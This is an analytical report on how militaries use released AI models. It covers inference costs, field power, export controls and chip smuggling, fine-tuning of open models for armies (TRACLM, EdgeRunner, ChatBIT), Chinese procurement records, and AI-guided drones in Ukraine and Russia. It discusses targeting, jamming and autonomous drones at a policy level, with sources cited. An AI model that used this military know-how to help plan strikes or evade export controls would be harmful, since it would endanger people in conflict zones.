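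Military use is also likely to be uneven. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of Kimi K3 at about $0.10 per million tokens at the cheapest rental price, if the chips are always busy. An army that buys enough chips for a crisis will leave many of them idle in peacetime, and if they are busy a tenth of the time, each token costs ten times as much. The army also needs spare servers in case some fail. If it keeps secret and unclassified work on separate air-gapped networks, it needs at least one copy of the model on each.

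Long reasoning takes more time and memory. Kimi K3 always reasons before it answers, though users can choose how much. At 118 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes about four seconds, but 20,000 tokens of reasoning beforehand add nearly three minutes. Meanwhile, the notes on those tokens fill working memory that other users could have had. A planner working on next week's supply routes can wait that long, but not an officer who needs an answer before an incoming drone arrives.

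*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. It attributed a factor of about three to better algorithms, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware and using only open-weight models to limit the effect of competition. Yet the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. An army that needs only today's quality of translation should therefore see its costs fall quickly, but not if it keeps switching to the best open-weight model.

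Two models of similar size can also differ greatly in cost. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and the preview of Mistral Large 4 both have about a trillion parameters, but the average task on the Artificial Analysis index cost $0.13 with Xiaomi's model and $1.13 with Mistral's at list price, according to Tom's Hardware. Part of that difference is what the two companies charge, so an army running its own copy should count the tokens each model uses on the army's tasks.

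Chips are also in short supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. A small defence ministry has to compete for chips with technology companies that order hundreds of thousands of them.

### Power, heat and weight in the field

Outside a data centre, electricity and cooling can be harder to provide than chips. Almost all the power a server draws turns into heat, and removing that heat takes more power. If cooling adds a third to the 14 kilowatts of a B300 server, the total is about 19 kilowatts. A diesel generator burns roughly 0.3 litres of fuel per kilowatt-hour, so running one copy of Kimi K3 on that server at full load would use almost 140 litres a day. Trucks have to bring the fuel forward, and the generator's noise and heat help the enemy find the headquarters.

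Data-centre servers are also heavy and delicate. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kg, and Nvidia specifies an air temperature between 5 and 30°C, so a tent in a desert summer would need air conditioning. Four of these servers, enough for Hyperstack's arrangement, weigh over half a tonne without racks and cables. Military computers usually have to survive vibration, shocks and dust, and salt spray at sea. Engineers can mount a server on shock absorbers inside a sealed, cooled shelter, but this adds weight and slows repairs.

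A large warship is the easiest of these places to run a big model. A destroyer generates several megawatts and already has cooling systems for its radar and other electronics, so a 14-kilowatt server adds little load. A vehicle is better suited to the 30-billion-parameter model. The gaming card draws about 575 watts and the whole computer perhaps 800, which a small generator or a large vehicle's electrical system can supply. The card needs a strong mount and filtered air because it is built for desktop use.

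A field headquarters can send hard questions to a large model in a distant data centre while the link works, and rely on a smaller model on its own workstation when jamming cuts the link. Staff need to know which model answered, because the smaller one makes more mistakes.

### Export controls, smuggling and rented chips

The United States has required licences to export its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A year later it extended the requirement to several dozen other countries, including many in the Middle East and Central Asia. The terms have changed several times. In January 2026, for example, the US government began reviewing H200 sales to China case by case instead of refusing them by default. A state that plans its armed forces around these chips can't be sure it will be able to buy more in five years.

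Export controls hinder a buyer who wants a large fleet of chips far more than one who wants enough to run a single copy of a model. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a smuggling network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $40,000 each, that is about 4,000 chips. The data centres that train the leading models use far more, but 4,000 would be enough to run about 125 copies of Kimi K3 at 32 chips each. A defence ministry that wants one copy needs to get only a few servers across a border. Gaming cards are even harder to control, and so are the edge modules that investigators have found in Russian weapons.

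A buyer of smuggled servers pays a middleman, gets no warranty or official repairs, and may not find spare parts when a chip fails. These problems are tolerable for a ministry running a handful of servers, but much less so for one running the 21 that a thousand agents would need.

China is another possible source of chips, though it has too few for its own needs and its armed forces also want them. Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI. That is still far more than a few copies of Kimi K3 need. But a state that buys Huawei's chips also needs software that runs its chosen model well on them. When Kimi K3 was released, vLLM announced support for it only on Nvidia and AMD chips.

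A state can also rent chips abroad. Hyperstack's 32 H100s cost $64 an hour, or about $560,000 for a year, and the user needs no generators or cooling plant. American export controls long covered chip shipments but largely left out remote use, though the United States has since tightened its rules on renting. Renting suits work that takes a few weeks and involves no secrets, such as fine-tuning a model on public documents before moving it to an air-gapped network. It is risky for wartime operations because the data sits on someone else's machines and the provider can close the account. A state that loses a rented cluster still has the model file, but may have to run a smaller model on the gaming cards it owns.

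## How militaries adapt released language models

An army first chooses and downloads an open-weight base model. To turn it into a tool for military staff, the army still has to fine-tune it on military text, connect it to documents and software, test it, and install it on a closed network.

### Choosing a base model

In October 2022, analysts at a US Army research centre ran T0, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on classified networks to summarise reports from a large exercise. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) reports that T0 did well on many documents but poorly on Army jargon and technical descriptions of equipment. The centre then built three generations of its own model, TRACLM, each on a newer base model: first a 3-billion-parameter model, then Meta's Llama 2, then a Mistral model, the last two with 7 billion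 parameters each.

The weights are free, but staff have to compare models in their own language and on their own hardware. Researchers working for the Brazilian Air Force compared three models on a laptop whose graphics card had 8 GB of memory. They gave the models ten multiple-choice questions in Portuguese, based on a manual for identifying radars and antennas (Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch, 2026, *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations*).

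| Model | Score, letter only | Time per question | Score, with reasons | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters | 8 | 43 seconds | 8 | 122 seconds |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14 billion | 8 | 142 seconds | 8 | 228 seconds |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 7 | 3 seconds | 5 | 44 seconds |

Only Llama fit in the graphics card's memory. The laptop had to keep moving the other two models' parameters between main memory and the card, which made those models much slower. Ten questions are too few to show that a model with 8 correct answers is better than one with 7, but the speed difference is large enough to matter to a buyer.

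### Fine-tuning on military text

The US Army team downloaded more than 4,300 unclassified publications, about 80 million tokens, from an Army website to use as training data. The team trained the first TRACLM on this text with little cleaning. For the second, it removed references and tables of contents, then added a round of training on 52,000 general questions and answers so that the model would reply to a user instead of just continuing the text. The second model still handled follow-up questions poorly.

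For the third version, the team used a larger open-weight model to write about 500,000 questions and answers from the Army publications. A program split the documents into chunks and prompted the larger model to write a question and answer on each, then grade the result. The program discarded a chunk after ten failed attempts. Training took 26 hours on four Nvidia A100 chips, and writing the questions brought the total to about 72 hours. If the whole job ran on those four chips, it used 288 chip-hours, which would cost less than $600 at the $2 an hour Hyperstack charges for the newer H100. Staff time cost far more, because the experiments took several months.

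A cheaper method called LoRA leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. If $W$ is one of the model's tables of parameters, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two much thinner tables. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million parameters. If $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096, training changes only about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. Chinese military researchers have used LoRA to teach Llama specialised terms, according to Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*.

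Careless fine-tuning can make a model worse. EdgeRunner AI, an American company that sells offline models to the military, trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records made from military documents and websites. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company needed more than 40 full training runs to find good settings. The most sensitive setting was the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. In two runs with otherwise identical settings, a learning rate ten times higher led to about 4.6 times as many errors on infantry questions. EdgeRunner has published its settings, so other teams can skip some of those runs.

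### Connecting the model to documents and software

Fine-tuning can teach a model an army's vocabulary and doctrine, but not the enemy's current position. *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), argued in 2024 that large models work like encyclopaedias and need fresh intelligence to judge a battlefield, according to *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future. The usual solution is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a store of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the user's question before the model answers.

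An assistant for Brazilian fighter pilots shows how this works. The system that Dantas (2026), in *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations*, describes splits a manual into overlapping segments of 1,200 characters. A small model converts each segment into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The program converts the pilot's question too, and compares it with each segment:

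$$\text{similarity} = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the question's list and $d$ is the segment's. The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The program picks the five closest segments but passes only 4,000 characters to the language model, enough for about three full segments.

Three pilots rated three open-weight models' answers to five questions about tactics. The averages ranged from 4.0 to 4.4 out of 5. Every pilot gave every model a 3 on the question about the weaknesses of a formation called the Fighting Wing. All three models had received the same passages, so the problem was probably the search that found them, and a better language model would probably have made little difference.

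The system that Dantas and his colleagues tested on the laptop searches more carefully. It first finds 20 candidate passages, then a second model compares each one with the question and keeps at most five. Another model writes captions for diagrams so the search can find them too. When a user rejects an answer and explains why, the program adds the explanation to later prompts as a rule, which changes the model's behaviour without training.

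The software for all this is free, but somebody has to scan the manuals, remove outdated editions and decide who may see what. Using live intelligence takes more work. Haver describes a patent from a research institute of the state arms maker Norinco for adapting the Chinese open model ChatGLM with reports from human agents, intercepted signals, satellite images and other intelligence. The method would use nine datasets, and military specialists would have to check and supplement the training examples drawn from them.

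### Testing the result

To evaluate an adapted model, a military needs tests that cover its own doctrine. EdgeRunner wrote four such tests, on infantry work, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. It used them to compare its model with GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. Of the twelve comparisons, EdgeRunner's model clearly won three, GPT-5 clearly won two, and seven were ties.

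A tie here means only that the test didn't show a clear difference between the models. In one of the cyber ties, EdgeRunner's model made 39% more errors than GPT-5, but with 142 questions the difference could have been chance. One of GPT-5's clear wins was in battlefield medicine at high effort, where EdgeRunner's model made about 69% more errors, a gap that would matter more to a medic than the overall tally.

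EdgeRunner sells the model and keeps the tests secret, though it offers to let US military staff audit them. It made three of the four tests with much the same software it used to write the model's training data, so their phrasing may have favored the model, although army officers later checked them. A former Army cyber expert wrote the fourth test by hand, and EdgeRunner's model did not clearly win on it. Even so, the results suggest that a model small enough for a laptop can come close to a leading closed model of 2025 on questions about doctrine, though they don't show that it can plan an operation.

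In Brazil, four image analysts took the same ten-question test as the models and could consult the manual. Three scored 10 and one scored 8. The system scored 8, matching only the lowest of the four, though Dantas and colleagues describe this as matching the human score. The system took 7 minutes, or 20 when it also had to give the reasons an analyst needs to check its answers. The analysts took 26.5 minutes on average. The researchers have not yet measured whether analysts work better with the system than without it.

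Adapted models also need to be tested for refusals, because civilian safeguards can flag ordinary military requests as harmful. EdgeRunner was still preparing these tests when it published its results.

### Installing it on a closed network

On an air-gapped network, staff have to carry in the weights, the program that runs them, the search model and the document index, usually after a security check of each. They have to repeat this for every update. Neither the Brazilian researchers nor EdgeRunner estimated the cost of this work.

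The models can run on ordinary computers. In EdgeRunner's measurements, gpt-oss-20b generated 262 tokens per second on an RTX 5090, 95 on a high-end Apple laptop and 23 on a light one, which is still faster than most people read.

FitzGerald and colleagues also estimated what the same work would cost with GPT-5 online. A user who asks 25 questions each working day would cost about $249 a year, and a program that checks a stream of data every minute would cost about $14,454. A local model avoids those charges, but the army must still pay for hardware, electricity and support staff, which the estimate leaves out. For an officer who asks a few questions a day, cost alone therefore hardly justifies a local model, and secrecy and unreliable links are better reasons to use one.

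### ChatBIT and Meta's licence

The best-known military adaptation of an open-weight model is ChatBIT. It drew wide attention in November 2024 through a Reuters story, which also ran in Daily Maverick as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). Six Chinese researchers, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, built it from Llama 13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta introduced in early 2023. They trained it on 100,000 military dialogue records, according to Mobile World Live, so it could process intelligence and help with operational decisions.

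Some reports, including one in Tom's Hardware, mistakenly credited ChatBIT with about 90% of GPT-4's performance. Cheung attributes that figure to Vicuna-13B, another adaptation of Llama, which the researchers had compared with ChatBIT. Vicuna's developers had claimed 90% of the quality of ChatGPT, which was then a weaker model than GPT-4. They used GPT-4 only as the judge, in an evaluation they themselves called non-scientific.

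ChatBIT beat Vicuna on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. Training on military dialogues would raise these scores by changing the model's wording, even if its answers became no more accurate. The researchers also gave examples, such as a question about the US Army Research Laboratory that ChatBIT answered correctly and Vicuna did not. But they didn't fully explain how they tested the model or say whether anyone had used it in the field.

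Fine-tuning needs much less data than training from scratch, and the second TRACLM learned to answer questions from 52,000 examples. Joelle Pineau, a professor who was also a vice-president at Meta, was therefore a little unfair when she told Reuters that ChatBIT's 100,000 records were a drop in the ocean compared with the data that models normally train on. The records were probably enough to teach an old model military vocabulary, but not to make it a reliable analyst. ChatBIT's creators seem to have agreed, since they warned that current language models invent too much for direct use in intelligence work.

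Other Chinese arms makers experimented with Llama. Researchers at the aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while a second program made the rapid adjustments. In a simulation, the combination raised the jamming score by 25 to 31%. Norinco's researchers worked on a version of Llama 2 that would control simulated troops in training exercises.

Meta's licence prohibited all such military use. Responding to the ChatBIT story, Meta said that one outdated model was irrelevant to the competition between the United States and China. On 4 November 2024, three days after the story appeared, it announced an exception that let US government agencies and their contractors use Llama for defence and national security. Until then, the ban had probably restrained American contractors more than Chinese researchers, because contractors have lawyers and can lose government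 business, and Meta had no realistic way to sue the Academy of Military Sciences.

Licences matter even less to the PLA now that it has good Chinese models to choose from. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under a licence with no ban on military use.

### What Chinese procurement records show

Several teams have searched the PLA's public procurement notices for signs of which models it wants. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* focuses on DeepSeek's models. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers AI of every kind. Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records for an article that The Jerusalem Post carried. Their counts overlap, so they can't be added together.

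| Source | What it counted | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Haver | Over 150 references to DeepSeek, some to the same document | February to May 2025 |
| Jamestown Foundation | Dozens of documents asking for tools based on DeepSeek | Six months of 2025 |
| Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post | A dozen tenders naming DeepSeek and one naming Qwen | 2025 |
| Probasco and colleagues | Over 9,000 requests for AI of all kinds | 2023 and 2024 |

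The requests range from office work to attack. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes several. One unit wanted a DeepSeek system for translating, writing documents, analyzing flight paths and comparing images. Another wanted a cyber operations training range that would connect to DeepSeek and offer "intelligent penetration". Others asked for help with propaganda and with controlling groups of unmanned vehicles.

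The same records contain hundreds of requests for American AI hardware. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen export-controlled Nvidia H100s to use with "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B in research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. Three H100s could hold both models at 16 bits per parameter (about 204 GB), so the laboratory probably planned to do more than run one copy of each. "DeepSeek-70B" is probably a version of R1 that DeepSeek distilled into one of Meta's Llama models, in which case the laboratory was still relying on Meta's work.

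Another unit asked for a server with H20s, a less powerful Nvidia chip, and a third wanted to rent computing time on a system with V100s or A100s. Reuters also found 35 patent applications from military-linked universities that mentioned A100s, compared with 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters couldn't tell whether the universities had bought the A100s before the American ban.

Tenders show what a unit wants and patent applications describe designs, but neither proves that anything was built. Even a signed contract doesn't prove that the system works or that troops use it. Reuters couldn't establish whether all the products had been built. Haver found only three likely purchases, or attempted purchases, of generative AI for intelligence work, including a system for early warning of disease outbreaks. Another fifteen were plausible but unconfirmed. It was unclear from the DeepSeek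 documents whether the PLA was using those models for intelligence at all.

Most of the evidence that militaries use released models comes from people with an interest in promoting their own work. TRS, a Chinese software company, told investors that several defence departments and two military universities were among the customers for an intelligence model it had based on DeepSeek. A senior fighter designer said that his team was using DeepSeek in aeronautical research. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters couldn't verify this claim, and the speed would be of little use if the assessments were poor.

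Most of the requests that Probasco and colleagues studied had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments more than large deployments. The true scale could be larger, because classified purchases don't appear in public notices, or smaller, because some requests may have led to nothing.

The buyers rely heavily on civilian firms. Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts that the Jamestown Foundation identified. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) found a similar pattern for AI contracts in general, with almost three-quarters of the 338 winners being newer suppliers that reported no state ownership. An open-weight model suits this arrangement because a small firm can adapt it without a deal with the laboratory that trained it.

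Chinese officers also have doubts about DeepSeek's models. Jamestown cites researchers who found that the models sometimes assigned targets too aggressively and that their response times varied. The full R1 model has 671 billion parameters and would need about 336 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, so a drone could carry only a much smaller distilled version. Other Chinese papers nonetheless describe DeepSeek as small enough for drones.

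### American contractors and gpt-oss

American military contractors had long worked with open-weight models from Meta and others, but they couldn't install OpenAI's models on their own machines until it released gpt-oss in August 2025. CSET's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025) summarises a WIRED article from that November, which reported strong interest from the US military and its contractors, who wanted systems they could customise and run offline. The contractors' early results were mixed, and some told WIRED that gpt-oss trailed competing models in abilities they needed. For example, it handles only text, while intelligence staff also work with recordings and images. One contractor, EdgeRunner, had more success because it trained gpt-oss further.

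The US military once had to use open weights to run OpenAI's technology on classified systems. In 2026 OpenAI agreed to provide its closed models for classified work, along with security-cleared engineers to help the government use them. It had not done so earlier because it did not consider its safeguards ready. A laptop without a connection still needs a model stored on it, but the United States can now choose between open and closed models for work in a secure data centre. Smaller states have less bargaining power with developers of closed models, and Ukraine is basing a national language model on open weights.

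### Whether personal data in a model helps find targets

Developers train commercial models on huge collections of web pages, which include private people's names, photographs and posts. *Mind the Gap* (2024), by Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, argues that this data makes the models useful for surveillance and targeting. It also argues that policymakers have worried too much about AI helping to build biological or chemical weapons, and too little about the intelligence and targeting work that armed forces already use AI for. Developers can't reliably stop personal data in a model from contributing to such work, and once the weights are public, any adversary can use them. The paper concludes that it may be necessary to keep personal data out of commercial models, and to keep military systems separate from those models.

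The main difficulty with this argument is that targeting depends on recent information. A team that wants to find someone needs to know where that person is today, while a model's parameters contain an incomplete and sometimes false record of what was on the web months or years ago. A state can collect fresh data itself and give it to the model through retrieval. Chinese buyers appear to want this. In April 2025, one asked for a service that would continuously gather news and social media posts and use a large model to analyse them. The model adds a general ability to read, translate and compare, and most of that ability would probably remain if developers removed personal data from training.

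This ability may come partly from the personal data. A model trained on millions of profiles may be better at recognizing that two accounts with different spellings of a name belong to the same person. Researchers could test this by training two models, one with personal data and one without, and comparing how well they match such accounts. If the difference were small, removing personal data would protect people's privacy but do little to hinder an army that collects its own data.

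## Small vision models on drones in Ukraine

The best-documented case of freely available AI models changing results on a battlefield is the use of small vision models, not language models, on Ukrainian drones. Since 2024, Ukrainian companies have been retraining open-source vision models on footage from the front and putting them on cheap strike drones. Most of these are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies into the target using live video from the drone's camera.

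### How a drone stays on target without its pilot

An ordinary FPV drone needs its radio link until impact, but the link is most likely to fail just before then. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block radio signals within about 200 to 300 metres, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. Hills or buildings between the drone and its pilot can also block the link.

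Onboard guidance covers this last stretch. The pilot locks on to a truck before the drone enters the jammer's range, and the drone's edge module steers from there. At 20 metres per second, a drone crosses 300 metres in 15 seconds, so the software replaces the pilot only briefly.

The simplest form of the software, known as pixel lock, follows a patch of the image. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares this to the focus tracking that good cameras have had for years. Pixel lock can easily lose a truck that drives into shadow or behind trees. A vision model trained to recognise vehicles works better because it can still identify the truck after the pixels change. Much of Ukraine's vision software builds on free models such as YOLOv8, whose versions range from about 3 million to 68 million parameters.

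Pixel lock can work without a trained model, so open models don't account for all the drones that hit their targets despite jamming. The published success rates don't separate hits made with a trained model from hits made without one.

### What the CSIS study found

Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. She found that Ukrainian engineers saved time and money by starting from open-source vision models instead of building their own. They retrained the models on front-line data, often for one type of drone or one sector of the front, as she explained in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*. A tank looks different from a high-flying reconnaissance drone than from an FPV drone near the ground, and the type of camera also matters.

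Small specialised models were more accurate on drone footage than one large model used for everything. They also run on cheap chips. One company's module, with a camera and a computer, cost about $50 to $100.

The study's best-known finding is that onboard guidance raised the success rate of strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. CSIS bases these figures on interviews in which several people from different military organisations and companies agreed that they were correct. This is stronger evidence than one company's advertisement, but weaker than a controlled trial, which would randomly assign drones with and without guidance to similar targets under the same jamming and count every launch. Without such a trial, part of the improvement could come from better pilots, easier targets or the digital cameras that often replace analogue ones when a drone gets a guidance module.

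The success rate also depends on which drones the interviewees counted. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones, 40 crash or get shot down on the way, and 45 of the other 60 hit their targets. The success rate is 75% for drones that reached the target area, but 45% for all drones launched.

The success rate without onboard guidance also varies, and operators in the same study put it at 30 to 50% for highly skilled pilots. A rise to 70–80% would give those pilots 1.4 to 2.7 times as many hits, compared with the three to four times that Bondar gives as the general improvement. The software may therefore help inexperienced pilots most. Soldiers can learn to use it in a day or less, which is valuable to an army short of trained pilots.

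Bondar also reports that a guided strike often takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. These figures largely restate the difference in success rates, since a unit needs on average about eight drones per hit at a 12% success rate ($1/0.12 \approx 8.3$) and 1.3 at 75%.

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes guidance modules, made a similar claim. He told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20% to 80% in preliminary results. His figure is weak as independent confirmation because he sells the product and Bondar had already interviewed him for her study. Bondar suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

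In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it produced that year, though Bondar cautioned that the true number could be much higher. She estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. Breaking Defense suggested that this would increase killing power twelve-fold. But if half the drones hit four times as often and the rest stayed the same, the fleet would hit only 2.5 times as often, so most of a twelve-fold increase would have to come from building more drones.

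### Why some pilots avoid onboard guidance

Pilots with a clear video feed often prefer to fly the drone themselves. In *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, Watling (2025) quotes an experienced drone commander who said that pixel lock greatly reduces effectiveness against most targets. The exceptions are air-defence systems, other drones and jamming antennas, whose regular outlines make them easier to follow. A pilot from Ukraine's 110th Mechanised Brigade told Euromaidan Press (2025) that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" and struggled with vehicles on uneven ground.

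These complaints can be true even if guidance greatly improves results under jamming. Suppose a pilot with a working link hits the target half the time, and the software hits it 40% of the time. If jamming cuts the link in four attacks out of five, the pilot alone succeeds in only 10% of attacks, and the software succeeds four times as often. If the link fails in only one attack out of ten, the pilot alone succeeds in 45% and does better without the software.

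The value of onboard guidance therefore depends on what else a unit has. A fibre-optic drone trails a thin cable that carries its video and commands, so radio jamming can't cut the link. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk et al., 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, describes such drones as a much simpler answer to jamming than computer vision. The pilot from the 110th Brigade expected them to become more common. Guidance also can't solve other problems Watling lists, such as bad weather, payloads too small for many targets, and how easily soldiers can shoot down FPV drones.

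### Strikes and trials in 2026

AI guidance is now much more common. In September 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. The ministry gave no starting number, so this could mean a rise from 100 strikes to 1,000 or from 1,000 to 10,000. The increase also doesn't show whether the drones had become more accurate. If units launched twenty times as many drones and hit ten times as many targets, the hit rate would have halved.

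The same announcement describes Ukraine's first large test of automatic guidance under a single set of rules. Seven companies took part, each with a multirotor drone that could carry at least 2 kg. The drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their systems for purchase.

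If a drone hits with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of passing is

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

At $p = 0.76$, each company has about an 86% chance of passing, which is equivalent to six passes out of seven, so the result fits the 70–80% in the CSIS study. But if every company had a true hit rate of 60%, there would still be about a 23% chance of six or more passing, so the trial doesn't establish the rate precisely. The ministry also didn't mention jamming, camouflage or decoys, all of which drones face at the front.

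An earlier trial, in April 2026, did include jamming. FPV drones from eight manufacturers flew up to 25 km and hit targets under several kinds of electronic interference, according to LB.ua's *Міноборони протестувало нове покоління FPV-дронів* (2026). Only some of the drones completed every task, and the trial wasn't specifically a test of AI guidance.

Sources outside the ministry also give some evidence of wider use. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot described hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 km away, which he said would have been impossible without the guidance. Axe's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) reports that AI guidance spread widely among FPV drones in 2025 and larger fixed-wing drones in 2026. In May 2026, analysts identified 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles by drones with ranges of 30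 to 200 km, according to *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. Russia lost more territory than it gained that month, for the first time in years. RSIS links the strikes to the territorial losses, but the timing alone can't establish how much the drones contributed, or how much of their effect came from AI rather than their longer range.

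Target recognition is still less reliable than the trial results might suggest. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see, according to *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* (Euromaidan Press, April 2026). In the same article, the founder of a German company said its model identified Russian equipment with over 80% certainty. The percentages he showed on screen appear to be the model's own confidence scores, which don't measure how often it is right.

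Most of Ukraine's footage comes from cheap analogue cameras. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that models trained on it could tell a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one or a soldier from a civilian. When a pilot chooses the target, the pilot is responsible for making these distinctions, but a drone that chose among people by itself would be far more dangerous.

### Nvidia computers in Russian weapons

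Russia appears to be testing drones that make the final choice of target themselves. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One explosion killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian officials and drone experts attributed the deaths to a fully autonomous drone.

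The investigators examined wreckage of that drone and other Molniyas, a cheap Russian type, that had struck the city. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people had flown in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orins, edge modules that cost a few hundred dollars, inside the drones. One module was unencrypted, so they could read its stored images of the terrain and the code specifying which kinds of target to recognise and attack.

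A human still chose the general target. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where its software selected an object, apparently a propane tank, on the final approach. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby without reaching the tank.

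The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but it doesn't show that the drone selected a target, since a drone without a link could also fly to a fixed point. The code is stronger evidence of target selection, though only Ukrainian experts are known to have examined it. They showed reporters two damaged guidance systems from Russian drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the published photographs showed its Jetson Orin. The photographs don't include the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

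Investigators have found the same module in other Russian weapons. In August 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence said it had found one in the S-71 Monochrome, a new air-launched cruise missile. The agency said the module might indicate the use of AI, according to Censor.NET's *DIU has detected Nvidia Jetson in Russian "Monochrom" missile*, but the discovery doesn't establish what the module did. Jetson Orins also process images on the Vector, a German reconnaissance drone that Ukraine uses.

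The published accounts don't name the vision model on the Russian drones, so they don't prove that Russia used open weights. But Russia can download the same free models as Ukraine. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* cites military experts who say the two countries' systems work on similar principles but differ in speed, memory and computing power. Ukraine encrypts the models it has retrained on its own data because an enemy who captured a drone could otherwise copy them and benefit from that training.

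### Why resale defeats controls on small modules

Nvidia doesn't sell Jetson computers in Russia, and the United States restricts exports for Russian military use. According to Mint, the company told the New York Times that it sells them to students, developers and start-ups, and that it can't track later sales. Jetsons also have civilian industrial uses, such as finding defects in gearboxes at a Japanese car-parts maker, so a distributor can't easily tell an order for factory cameras from an order for drones. A buyer can also resell the computers to someone the distributor doesn't know.

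The module in the cruise missile dates from March 2025, after Western countries had imposed sweeping restrictions on exports to Russia, so it can't have come from stock imported before the restrictions. Nobody has publicly traced how it reached Russia. The Insider reports that US officials have described China and Hong Kong as major transit points for restricted technology, and Ukrainian authorities estimate that about 60% of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China.

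These modules are useful one at a time, whereas buyers need data-centre chips in expensive servers. A thousand modules at $300 each would cost $300,000 and fit in a car. A control that stopped 90% of shipments would still let through enough for a test campaign like the one in Zaporizhzhia, and a buyer could place more orders through other companies. Tighter checks on distributors could raise the price and interrupt supply, which would hinder mass production more than experiments.

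A drone does not always need a Jetson. The Fourth Law's module costs less than a third as much and can keep a drone on a target its pilot has chosen. Stopping sales of powerful modules might therefore slow the development of drones that search for targets themselves but barely affect simpler guidance.

### What Ukraine had besides the models

A downloaded vision model can recognise common objects such as cars and people, but it needs further training to identify a particular type of air-defence vehicle under a camouflage net. Ukraine had the footage for that training. Its Delta system, which combines reports from across the front on a digital map, receives tens of terabytes of video, photographs, sound and text each day, according to CSIS.

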